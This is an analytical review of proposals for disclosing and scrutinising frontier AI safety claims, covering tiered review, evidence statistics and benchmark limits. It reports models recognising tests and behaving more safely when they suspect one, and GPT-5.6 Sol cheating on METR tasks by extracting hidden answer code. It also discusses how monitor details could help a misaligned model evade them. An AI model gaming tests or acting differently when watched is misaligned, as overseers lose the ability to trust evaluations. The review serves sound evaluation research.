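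In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues called on NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to set disclosure rules for papers that make safety claims about frontier models. In most machine-learning research, the more consequential a claim is, the more reproducible other researchers expect it to be. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that frontier safety claims often reverse this pattern, which they call the "evidential inversion". A paper on image recognition usually comes with code, model weights and a fixed test set, although little depends on the result. A harmlessness test usually comes with only a summary score. Summaries of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, are mostly prose without a protocol, even when they cover help with biological weapons. The conclusion that a model poses low risk to society matters most to governments, but the method behind it is almost impossible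 to trace.

This ranking rests on transparency indexes and examples, and nobody has measured it across a sample of papers. Danger explains part of the pattern, since a test of weapon-making help is more dangerous to publish than a set of labelled photographs. But it doesn't explain why developers leave out the instructions they gave graders or their reasons for choosing a threshold, which Vishwarupe and colleagues list as typical gaps. Such details can change the result, and they cite research showing that reported differences in attack success rates often come from how teams measure attacks rather than from the attacks themselves.

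Vishwarupe and colleagues' main case is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which they chose because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure then available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, key sections of the risk assessment were still redacted, the capability tests relied substantially on Anthropic's internal methods, and outsiders could not reproduce the claims relevant to safety. One release isn't enough to establish how common the problem is, but it supports their narrower point that even a relatively open developer left outsiders unable to rerun the tests that mattered for safety.

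Under the proposal, authors would attach a claim inventory to the paper. For each safety claim, they would state its scope, list the material needed to check it and request a disclosure tier. In the scope statement, they would identify the checkpoint (saved model version) they tested, the test environment, the safeguards and tools in place, and the remaining uncertainties. If the scope statement were vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited in scope, whatever its tier.

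| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and instructions for rerunning the test | Whatever the results ordinarily support |
| T2, controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | A strong but qualified claim |
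| T3, restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

Authors could keep a restricted claim in the paper as context but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, that safeguards are adequate or that the evidence supports release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. A paper whose main result depended on restricted evidence would not qualify as an empirical safety paper at the conference.

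Authors would request the tier, but reviewers could overrule them. In the first year, ordinary reviewers would check that the requested tier fitted the claim. In the second year, a confidential panel would inspect the material behind up to five papers per review cycle and could downgrade a request for secrecy that the material didn't justify. Claims about weapons, cyberattacks, deception or systemic-risk thresholds would go to the full panel of five to seven people, while a single specialist could review less hazardous material. From the third year, published papers would be labelled "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". If authors refused a downgrade, their claim would be marked down in the final review, and if they had requested controlled review in bad faith, their paper would be rejected.

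In an invented example, a submission claims that a model called Frontier-7B stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 test prompts. The panel publishes a statement that the claim is adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats. The AI judge that graded the answers disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the model had no tools for acting on its own, and nobody checked whether it had detected that it was being tested. If the judge disagreed at the same rate throughout, about 190 of the 2,400 grades would differ from the human majority's. The panel's statement is more informative than the tier label "Confidentially Reviewed", which includes none of these details.

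Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to five objections. The first is that safety tests can be too dangerous to release. They reply that controlled review involves no publication, and that medical ethics boards, reviewers of classified research and teams that handle software flaws already examine sensitive material in private. But they are inconsistent about the most dangerous tests. They cite live tests of whether an AI system can help with biological and similar weapons as too sensitive for confidential review, yet they would send claims about such weapons to a government institute equipped to examine them. The same study could therefore be classed as controlled in a country with such an institute and restricted elsewhere.

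Two further objections are that developers don't need NeurIPS, since they can publish safety claims themselves, and that stricter rules might encourage them to do so. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to the conference because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate reports lack. They add that companies already combine public reports with redactions and private sharing, and that a claim's failure to meet even the controlled tier is informative. These replies are persuasive for research papers, but developers make most of their release claims in system cards, which no conference reviews. A company that had to delete "below threshold" from a paper could still use the phrase in its system card.

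The fourth objection is that a reproducible laboratory result may not hold once people use the model. The reply is that a scope statement makes the gap visible but cannot close it. The last objection is that confidential reviewers might leak material or be too close to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three-year terms, access logs, a ban on local copies, and recusal for anyone who has written a paper with the submitters in the past five years. They concede that few people are qualified to review such claims and that some of them have ties to the companies.

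### The ECAISA code

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a wider set of duties, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). It covers the whole research record, from the study plan to corrections after publication. Navaie argues that safety researchers need stricter norms than other AI researchers because they must show what a system cannot be made to do, and because the worst case matters more to them than the average. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, they should study the other 0.1%. The code is meant to make claims auditable, so that outsiders can reconstruct and dispute them, but it does not certify any system as safe.

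A conference, funder or laboratory would score a paper on each of eight principles as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (meets). Scorers may use only the paper and the material it links to, and they choose the lower score when in doubt. An offer of data "on request" does not count as evidence.

| Principle | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Code, data and tests, or a list of what the authors withheld, with reasons, a route to access and a date or condition for reconsidering |
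| Full reporting | Failures and null results, funding and conflicts of interest, and a public way to correct errors |
| Evidence-proportional claims | Clear measures and baselines, enough detail to follow the experiment and at least one robustness check |
| Independent verification | Replication by another team, structured outside red-teaming or a package designed for outsiders to attack the result |
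| Stewardship of materials | Versioned files with a stable identifier, a licence and a statement of who maintains them |
| Red-teaming | A stated threat, systematic tests and a report of both successes and failures |
| Uncertainty accounting | A register of assumptions and unknowns, and a statement of the remaining risk |
| Decision relevance | Clear limits on what the claim implies and guidance on when to rely on it |

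The definitions are not fully settled. In Navaie's original list, the eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene", described as routines for exposing bias and labelling speculation, which is a different duty from advising decision-makers. The requirement for independent verification also varies. Under the rubric's summary, a package designed for outside attack counts only if somebody has taken it up, but under the detailed codebook a clearly defined protocol is enough, so authors could earn full marks before any outsider had checked anything.

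Authors who cannot publish everything would use a four-level disclosure ladder. L0 is full public release, and L1 is public release with redactions. At L2, authors share sensitive material with vetted outsiders. At L3, they announce what they are withholding and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or mitigations exist. The ladder has no level for permanent secrecy, though an author could keep postponing an L3 release.

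A separate scale ranks claims by how much depends on them. T0 covers exploratory work, whose authors need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. T1 covers findings that steer further research. T2 covers claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure, and T3 covers claims used to justify deployment or policy. T3 claims must satisfy all eight principles unless the authors document an exception for hazardous information.

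The "T" numbers in the two proposals are therefore unrelated. Vishwarupe and colleagues use T3 for the most secret evidence, which can support the least, while Navaie uses it for the most consequential claims, which need the most evidence. A developer's statement that a model is safe to release could be T3 on Navaie's scale and, if its evidence is public, T1 on the other.

A committee would have to approve each restriction on hazardous material. Its members would include the study's lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside specialist. A T3 claim would require a formal body with standing members and minutes. The committee would record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it, which level of the ladder applied and when to reconsider the decision. A public log would list the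 members' names and the categories of withheld material. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new. This process would replace developers' informal discretion with a traceable decision, although the lead researcher would help decide what to withhold from their own study.

### The trial of the rubric

Navaie tried the rubric on eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. He chose them for variety rather than at random, so their scores don't represent the field. Full reporting and uncertainty accounting averaged zero in all four research areas he covered. Evidence-proportional claims averaged 1 in every area. Red-teaming papers averaged 1.5 for red-teaming, the only average above 1.

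Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every area, but his figures show averages of 0.75 to 1.00 in three of the four areas. A score of 1 means strong internal checks but no independent ones, so the papers may still have lacked independent verification. In his separate pilot, he found no independent verification in any of ten papers.

To see whether two people would apply the rubric alike, a second coder scored three of the eight papers. With eight principles each, that gave 24 pairs of scores, of which 83% matched. Some matches would happen by luck, especially if both coders gave many zeros. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

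κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two coders matched on 83% of scores and chance would have produced 50%, kappa would be 0.33 divided by 0.50, or 0.66. Navaie obtained 0.79 with a weighted version, which gives a disagreement between 0 and 2 four times the weight of one between 0 and 1.

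By the usual conventions this is substantial agreement, but the sample is tiny. Even if all 24 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% agreement rate would run from roughly 64% to 93%, and scores from the same paper are unlikely to be independent. Navaie also discloses that the coding was in-house. The main limitation is that kappa measures only agreement between coders, who could agree perfectly on a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Nobody has yet tested whether papers with high scores hold up better. Navaie proposes to test this later by comparing matched papers and then running a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory.

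### Model X under both schemes

An example shows how the two schemes differ. Suppose a developer claims that Model X is below its threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon, which it sets at a rise of 10 percentage points in novices' success rate on a safe stand-in task. It gives 200 novices a version of the model with its refusals removed and another 200 only the internet. Eighteen succeed in the first group and 14 in the second. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +7. The whole interval lies below 10, so this study could support the claim if the developer ran it as described. The developer submits a paper that also reports a public biology quiz and 90 days of monitoring without a known incident.

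Under the rules of Vishwarupe and colleagues, the developer would list three claims. The quiz is public and supports a statement about Model X's score. The monitoring records are confidential and serve as background. The trial's tasks might help an attacker, so the developer would request controlled review by a panel. The panel could check whether participants had dropped out, whether the developer had run earlier trials and whether customers would get the tested checkpoint. If the panel was satisfied, "below threshold" could stay in the paper with its caveats. If the developer let no outsider see the trial records, even a good trial would not be enough to keep those words in the paper.

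Under Navaie's code, the claim would be deployment-critical because the developer uses it to justify release, so all eight principles would apply. The trial could be placed on the ladder at L2, for vetted outsiders, or at L3, for later release. At either level, the paper could score 2 for transparency if it listed and justified what it withheld, explained how to get access, and set a condition for reconsidering the decision to withhold.

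| What happens to the trial | Vishwarupe and colleagues | Navaie |
|---|---|---|
| An outside panel inspects the records | "Below threshold" stays, with caveats | Transparency can score 2, but independent verification scores only 1 |
| An outside team repeats the trial | "Below threshold" stays, with stronger support | Independent verification scores 2 |
| Nobody outside sees the records | "Below threshold" has to go | Transparency can still score 2, and independent verification scores 1 |

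The first row differs because ECAISA does not count inspecting records as independent verification. It requires an outsider to repeat or attack the result, or at least a package that lets them do so. Navaie is stricter here, but Vishwarupe and colleagues are stricter in the last row, because under their scheme secrecy automatically limits what the developer may claim. Under ECAISA, an unverified paper would fall short of the code unless its authors documented a hazard exception. But the rubric has no overall pass mark and no rule that removes the sentence, so a reader would have to notice the low score among seven others.

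Neither scheme would automatically penalise a smaller trial. A trial with 20 novices in each group could not rule out a rise far above the threshold, but it would have the same disclosure tier, and reviewers would have to raise any objection. Navaie's principle is that authors should match their claims to the evidence, but the codebook's criteria are measures, baselines, detail and a robustness check, and a small trial can meet them all. GRADE would lower the rating of the evidence for imprecision, so readers need a similar rating alongside either scheme.

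### Standards for particular claims

If the developer never submits a paper on Model X, the claim would appear only in a system card. STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting evaluations in such documents, beginning with chemical and biological tests. It applies to descriptions developers already publish and involves no conference panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues aligned their claim inventory with it. Navaie expects research that follows ECAISA to satisfy many of STREAM's criteria, but notes that STREAM doesn't address advance registration of study plans, independent attempts to break a result or structured registers of uncertainty. A developer could therefore describe its trial of Model X fully, but readers would still have to trust that it ran the trial as described.

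System cards normally appear when a model goes on sale, but the developer's staff may have been using it for months by then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. It includes models that customers can also use, because a public release doesn't remove the risks of giving a model access to the company's systems.

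Charnock and colleagues sort the disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Among other things, developers would report how long models work without human direction, whether staff have tried to make models evade their monitors, and what proportion of internal computing goes to these models. Recognising that companies might not answer everything, they give priority to four questions:

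- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and by what method?

Only the last question requires a number. Its answers are also the easiest to compare over time. For example, a fall from 90% to 40% would show that the company had reduced human review, even if its written policy hadn't changed.

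This proposal divides information by audience rather than ranking claims. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. The company would report every 90 days or after any significant change in its use of internal models, whichever came first. Charnock and colleagues have not defined a significant change, though they discuss a suggestion that companies update their reports when something invalidates their last published safety case. Under that rule, companies would not have to rewrite a report when little had changed, but they would have to notice for themselves that their safety case no longer held.

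Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports without access to the models and the systems around them. They argue that developers still have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written statement can be used against a company if it later proves false. But a company that overstated its human review might never be found out unless an employee spoke up or an outsider saw the records.

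Whitmer, McAlister and Huberty (2026), in *What Evidence Should a Safety Claim Require?*, propose ranking safety claims about mental-health products by the harm at stake. They object to companies advertising a single benchmark score as proof of safety. They sort an AI system's failures into four categories of severity, from cold or insufficient responses to knowingly enabling harm, and describe four types of evidence, from internal testing to real-world deployment. A company would state which category its claim addresses and provide evidence suited to that category. It would gather this evidence in an order that avoids exposing people at risk to an unvalidated system.

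The same problem could arise with any safety score. Suppose two products each handle 95 of 100 test conversations well. Both score 95, even if one product's five failures are cold replies and the other's are replies that help someone come to harm. A perfect record in the most harmful category may also mean little if few conversations test for it. A product that passes all ten such conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26% in that category, at 95% confidence.

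Whitmer and colleagues submitted this work as a preprint in August 2026, before peer review, and its public listing gives no affiliations or statement of interests. mHealthSpot's *Mental health app The Path raises $14.3M to build safer AI therapy* names an Anson Whitmer, apparently the lead author, as chief executive of The Path, an AI therapy company. Pennic (2026) reported that The Path scored 95 on a clinical safety benchmark where general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 65. Behavioral Health Tech's *Jen Huberty, PhD* describes a Jennifer Huberty, probably the third author, who runs a consultancy for digital health companies.

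If these identifications are correct, two of the three authors have a commercial interest in how buyers judge such products. The proposed standard would make a single score like The Path's 95 less useful for marketing, but it would also favour a specialised company that could afford real-world studies. Readers can check the argument about severity without trusting the authors, but the choice of categories and the evidence required for each deserve review by people who don't sell or advise on these products.

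### Gaming the ranks

Any scheme that attaches consequences to a rank encourages authors to seek the rank that suits them. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a company could exaggerate the danger of its material to avoid publishing it. In the first year, reviewers would see only the company's explanation for withholding the material, so they could reject an incoherent explanation but not a plausible false one. From the second year, the panel would be better able to reject plausible false explanations, but only for the few papers it could handle.

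A developer could also avoid the rules through wording, by reporting only descriptive scores in its paper and announcing the verdict on its website. Vishwarupe and colleagues do anticipate some kinds of avoidance. Their rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but also papers on smaller models that report any test of weapons uplift, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result, so a developer couldn't avoid them by testing a small but dangerous model.

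Navaie relies more on random checks. Conferences and funders would inspect the materials behind randomly chosen papers, and a lottery would select some T2 and T3 claims for independent reproduction or attack. If the lottery picked 10% of eligible claims, a developer that fabricated evidence for five would have about a 41% chance of having at least one selected. Contrary to Navaie's suggestion, the lottery alone would not stop laboratories from disguising strong claims as less important ones, because it excludes claims labelled T1 and ECAISA has no procedure for reviewing an author's choice of impact tier.

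The code's other defences include a public channel for reporting errors and a list of digital fingerprints for the released files. Readers could use the fingerprints to detect changes made to a file after publication, but not to detect a failed trial that the developer had left out from the start.

### Dangerous information and trade secrets

Controlled review is most justified for hazardous material, since a complete set of weapon-related prompts could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Even then, the developer of Model X could publish the number of participants, the success rates, the dropout rate and the threshold, and withhold only the tasks. Readers could then check the arithmetic, and outside reviewers could judge whether the tasks were realistic.

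The same approach works for safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the specific monitors that catch violations. A company can usually describe the training without exposing a weakness, but details of a monitor might help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues would share those details only with trusted outsiders. This protects the public only if the outsiders have the skill and time to find problems, and the public still has to trust their conclusions.

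Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding evidence, because disclosure would harm the company and not the public. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a single specialist privately review a proprietary but harmless test. Navaie compares AI developers with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects without revealing how to make the drug. But his committee's form covers who might misuse the material and how much harm would follow. There may be no one who could plausibly misuse a trade secret, so companies would be tempted to present trade secrets as hazards. A separate form for trade secrets would remove that temptation and let the committee ask whether the company could share the evidence under a confidentiality agreement.

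Some disclosures could also affect competition. Charnock and colleagues warn that news that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research might encourage rivals to do the same. They suggest publishing only broad summaries of how companies allocate computing power and giving the details to regulators or evaluators. Outside researchers would then lose one of the few numerical signs of how quickly AI research is being automated.

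### The cost to small groups

Small research groups have fewer secrets than large developers, so public disclosure is often easier for them. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would need only minutes to establish that the rules didn't apply, and that a full claim inventory might take several hours. For confidential review, they budget 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper and expect government institutes and similar hosts to provide the secure facilities. At 50 hours each, reviewing 100 papers would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and the pool of specialists is already small.

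Navaie's requirements would be harder for a small group to meet. Independently replicating the Model X trial would mean recruiting another 400 novices, which a large developer could afford and a university team probably could not. Navaie recognises that such demands could entrench the companies that already have the most computing power and access. He proposes replication grants, shared testing tools, computing credits and help preparing materials. He also suggests that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

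The lighter duties for exploratory work would help small groups developing new ideas, but not those challenging a developer's release decision, since their claims could also influence deployment. A critic with a small but worrying result might have to meet the same standard as the company whose reassurance it disputed. Neither proposal sets a lower standard for warnings than for reassurances, although a false reassurance about a biological weapon could do far more damage than a false alarm. Reviewers could let small groups publish warnings with their uncertainties stated, and leave the expensive replication to the developer or a public funder.

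## What tests of a model can support

Disclosure rules determine who can check a test, but how much the test can prove depends on its design, even if every record is disclosed. Developers rely mainly on four designs: benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), red-teaming, expert comparisons (which compare a model's answers with those of specialists given the same questions), and randomised uplift trials.

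A model passes a test if the result favours the safety claim, so it passes a test of dangerous ability by doing badly. The table uses GRADE's labels to grade how strongly a pass on each test design supports the claim that Model X is below its developer's biological-weapon threshold. These grades are rough judgements, and reviewers would still lower them for flaws in a particular study.

| Design | What a pass supports | What a fail supports | Starting grade of a pass |
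|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model seldom fails on questions like these | The model has the ability or weakness that the questions cover | Very low |
| Red-teaming | These testers found no way through in the time they had | At least one attack works | Low |
| Expert comparison | The model does worse than specialists on these questions | The model matches specialists on these questions | Low |
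| Randomised uplift trial | Any uplift for people like the participants is probably below the top of the confidence interval | The model helped novices with the stand-in task | High |

A failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass. A jailbreak that other people can reproduce proves that someone can break the safeguard, even if many earlier attempts were unsuccessful.

### What failure-free runs prove

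Suppose a tester sends Model X 300 harmful prompts and the model refuses them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

The same reasoning works for any number of runs. The upper limit is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

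(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no failures, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the upper limit on that rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this arithmetic to separate the claims that benchmarks can support from those they can't. If a model refuses all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, that puts its failure rate below about 0.6%. Kaur compared the sizes of eight test suites with the sizes needed and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

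Even a 1% upper limit on the failure rate may not be reassuring if an attacker can retry freely. At a 1% failure rate, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test, including the model version, safeguards, settings and kind of prompt. It does not cover an attacker who writes in another language or spreads a request over ten messages if the tester did neither.

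The runs must be independent too. If the tester used 30 prompts ten times each, and the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the 300 runs count as only 30. The upper limit is then about 10%. But running each prompt only once or twice can miss occasional failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that ran every combination of model, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) 100 times. Every model sometimes failed, even with the prompt and settings fixed. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time would produce none in three runs 97% of the time.

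Developers can also get a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, by testing repeatedly. If a model's true failure rate is 1% and its developer runs a fresh 300-prompt test after each of 20 ineffective fixes, the chance that at least one test is clean is about 63%. A reader who sees only the clean test would credit the fixes.

### Would a dangerous model have failed?

Passing a test is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that a dangerous model would have been less likely to pass than a safe one. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and 95% of safe models pass the test. Of the 900 safe models, 855 pass and 45 fail.

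| | If dangerous models pass 90% of the time | If dangerous models pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 90 | 10 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a pass | 90 of 945, or 9.5% | 10 of 865, or 1.2% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a fail | 10 of 55, or 18% | 90 of 135, or 67% |

A pass on the weak test barely changes the 10% starting chance that the model is dangerous, while a pass on the strong test cuts that chance by almost nine-tenths. Safe models pass both tests equally often, so a developer that tried them only on safe models could not tell which test was better.

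Kaur applies the same logic to benchmarks, asking how well a test with no failures distinguishes a risky model from one that fails half as often. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that the tested model is the risky one. If the risky model fails on 1% of prompts, 520 prompts without a failure lower that chance to about 0.8%. If it fails on only 0.1%, the same result lowers the chance only to about 7.9%, because either model would probably have produced no failures.

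A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones is a more efficient remedy than a longer test. In one of Kaur's examples, a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If this campaign fails to break a model, that result is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts in the 0.1% case. A campaign that breaks 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence about safety, even though it breaks dangerous models just as often.

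These rates are illustrations, and Kaur did not estimate them for any real campaign. Developers seldom know how often a dangerous model would pass their tests, because they have few models they know to be dangerous. They could make one, for example by training a hidden flaw into a copy of Model X, and then see whether the testers find it.

### Evaluation awareness

If dangerous models can tell when they are being tested and behave better when they are, more of them will pass. If every dangerous model passed, a pass in the example above would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 10.5%, because some safe models still fail by accident.

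Models can often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each was. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest.

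The scores depend on how researchers ask. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model understated the ability of others by up to 0.08. Models of every family also found transcripts written by one Claude model the most lifelike, so the mix of transcripts could change the ranking. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, they treat the scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

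There is less evidence on whether models act on their suspicions that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, includes an analysis of the reasoning that models wrote before they acted. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that it might be in a test, it behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes, compared with 39% otherwise. Two other open-weight models also behaved unsafely less often when they wrote this. If suspicion caused the difference, simulations would make these models look safer than they are. But the most obviously staged episodes may also have had the most obvious hazards, and the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model poured a substance after reasoning that the test probably called for it.

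A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so written suspicion is also an incomplete measure of test awareness. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that instead altered the internal activity associated with test awareness, which changed behaviour relevant to safety. Such experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation, but they require access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

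*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was in a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, was more positive, telling NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

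Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's results together with a measure of how easily models can tell that it is a test. A clean result for Model X would deserve more weight if the model couldn't distinguish the test from ordinary use than if the test was obvious.

### Elicitation and scoring

A model can also pass because the testers failed to bring out its full ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability: the testers considered every relevant route to harm, no model could do the dangerous task while failing the safe task that stands in for it, and the testers brought out the model's full ability. If Model X could help a novice by a route that the safe task leaves out, a poor score on that task would be little evidence that Model X lacks the dangerous ability.

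Barnett and Thiergart consider the elicitation assumption easier to defend for misuse than for models acting on their own. For misuse, testers need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could. A developer can make this possible by giving testers a version without safety training and letting them train it further, while customers get only a monitored service. Testers also need time, and SecureBio had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra, according to NPR. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to come close to the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to show that testers had done so. They wanted regulators to halt development when a company could not justify its assumptions. A regulator could require companies to list their assumptions without adopting that penalty.

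Even when a model tries hard, the result can depend on what the testers count as success. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

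| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. A developer could play down its model's abilities without stating anything false by publishing only the figure that counts cheating as failure.

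METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. Anyone who cites METR's evaluation to support the threshold claim should grade the benchmark scores and the trend rather than the time-horizon test.

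### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can cover the wrong things even if it is large, well scored and hard for a model to recognise as a test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that the designers had already defined. They also found that 89% used fixed data and 68% relied on single exchanges, although people hold long conversations with models and let them act over many steps. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks manually and advise treating the counts as indicative.

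They also found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or solely on a pass-fail rate, which does not show how often each kind of request occurs or how much harm a failure causes. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

Yu and colleagues propose correcting for frequency by multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of prompt by how common such prompts are in real use. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, these made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries. Multiplying gives about 1 failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and 1 per 110 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which their formula does not produce.) The model failed about seven times as often on sexual-content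 prompts as on self-harm prompts, but the expected number of failures is about 800 times as high. This calculation leaves out severity, and one self-harm failure may matter more than many sexual-content failures.

Yu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks don't adequately support the claim that a system is safe to deploy. Kaur objects to dismissing benchmarks as nearly worthless, because a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. The two positions are compatible, since Kaur's calculation of whether there are enough prompts assumes that the prompts resemble real use, and Yu and colleagues' review gives reasons to doubt that assumption for many benchmarks. A developer could reasonably use AdvBench to claim that a model seldom complies with blunt harmful requests, but not that it is safe to release.

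### Comparing attack success rates

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attack worked. Companies use it to claim that a new model is safer than an old one, and researchers use it to claim that one attack is better than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons need rates that measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Many published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

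One study reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for a rival. It generated 392 responses per prompt for the first method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one response per prompt for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%, so the difference in the number of attempts could by itself produce a gap of this kind.

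Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated each prompt to a small Llama 2 model without using a jailbreak. Within 50 attempts per prompt at a high temperature, they obtained a harmful answer for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much the jailbreak had added.

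Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful, can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems. The judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly, yet it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failures, while on the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Researchers can correct for such errors only if they have measured the error rates separately for each system.

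The prompts can also be flawed. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities. Whether a model answers or refuses such prompts is poor evidence of how safe it is.

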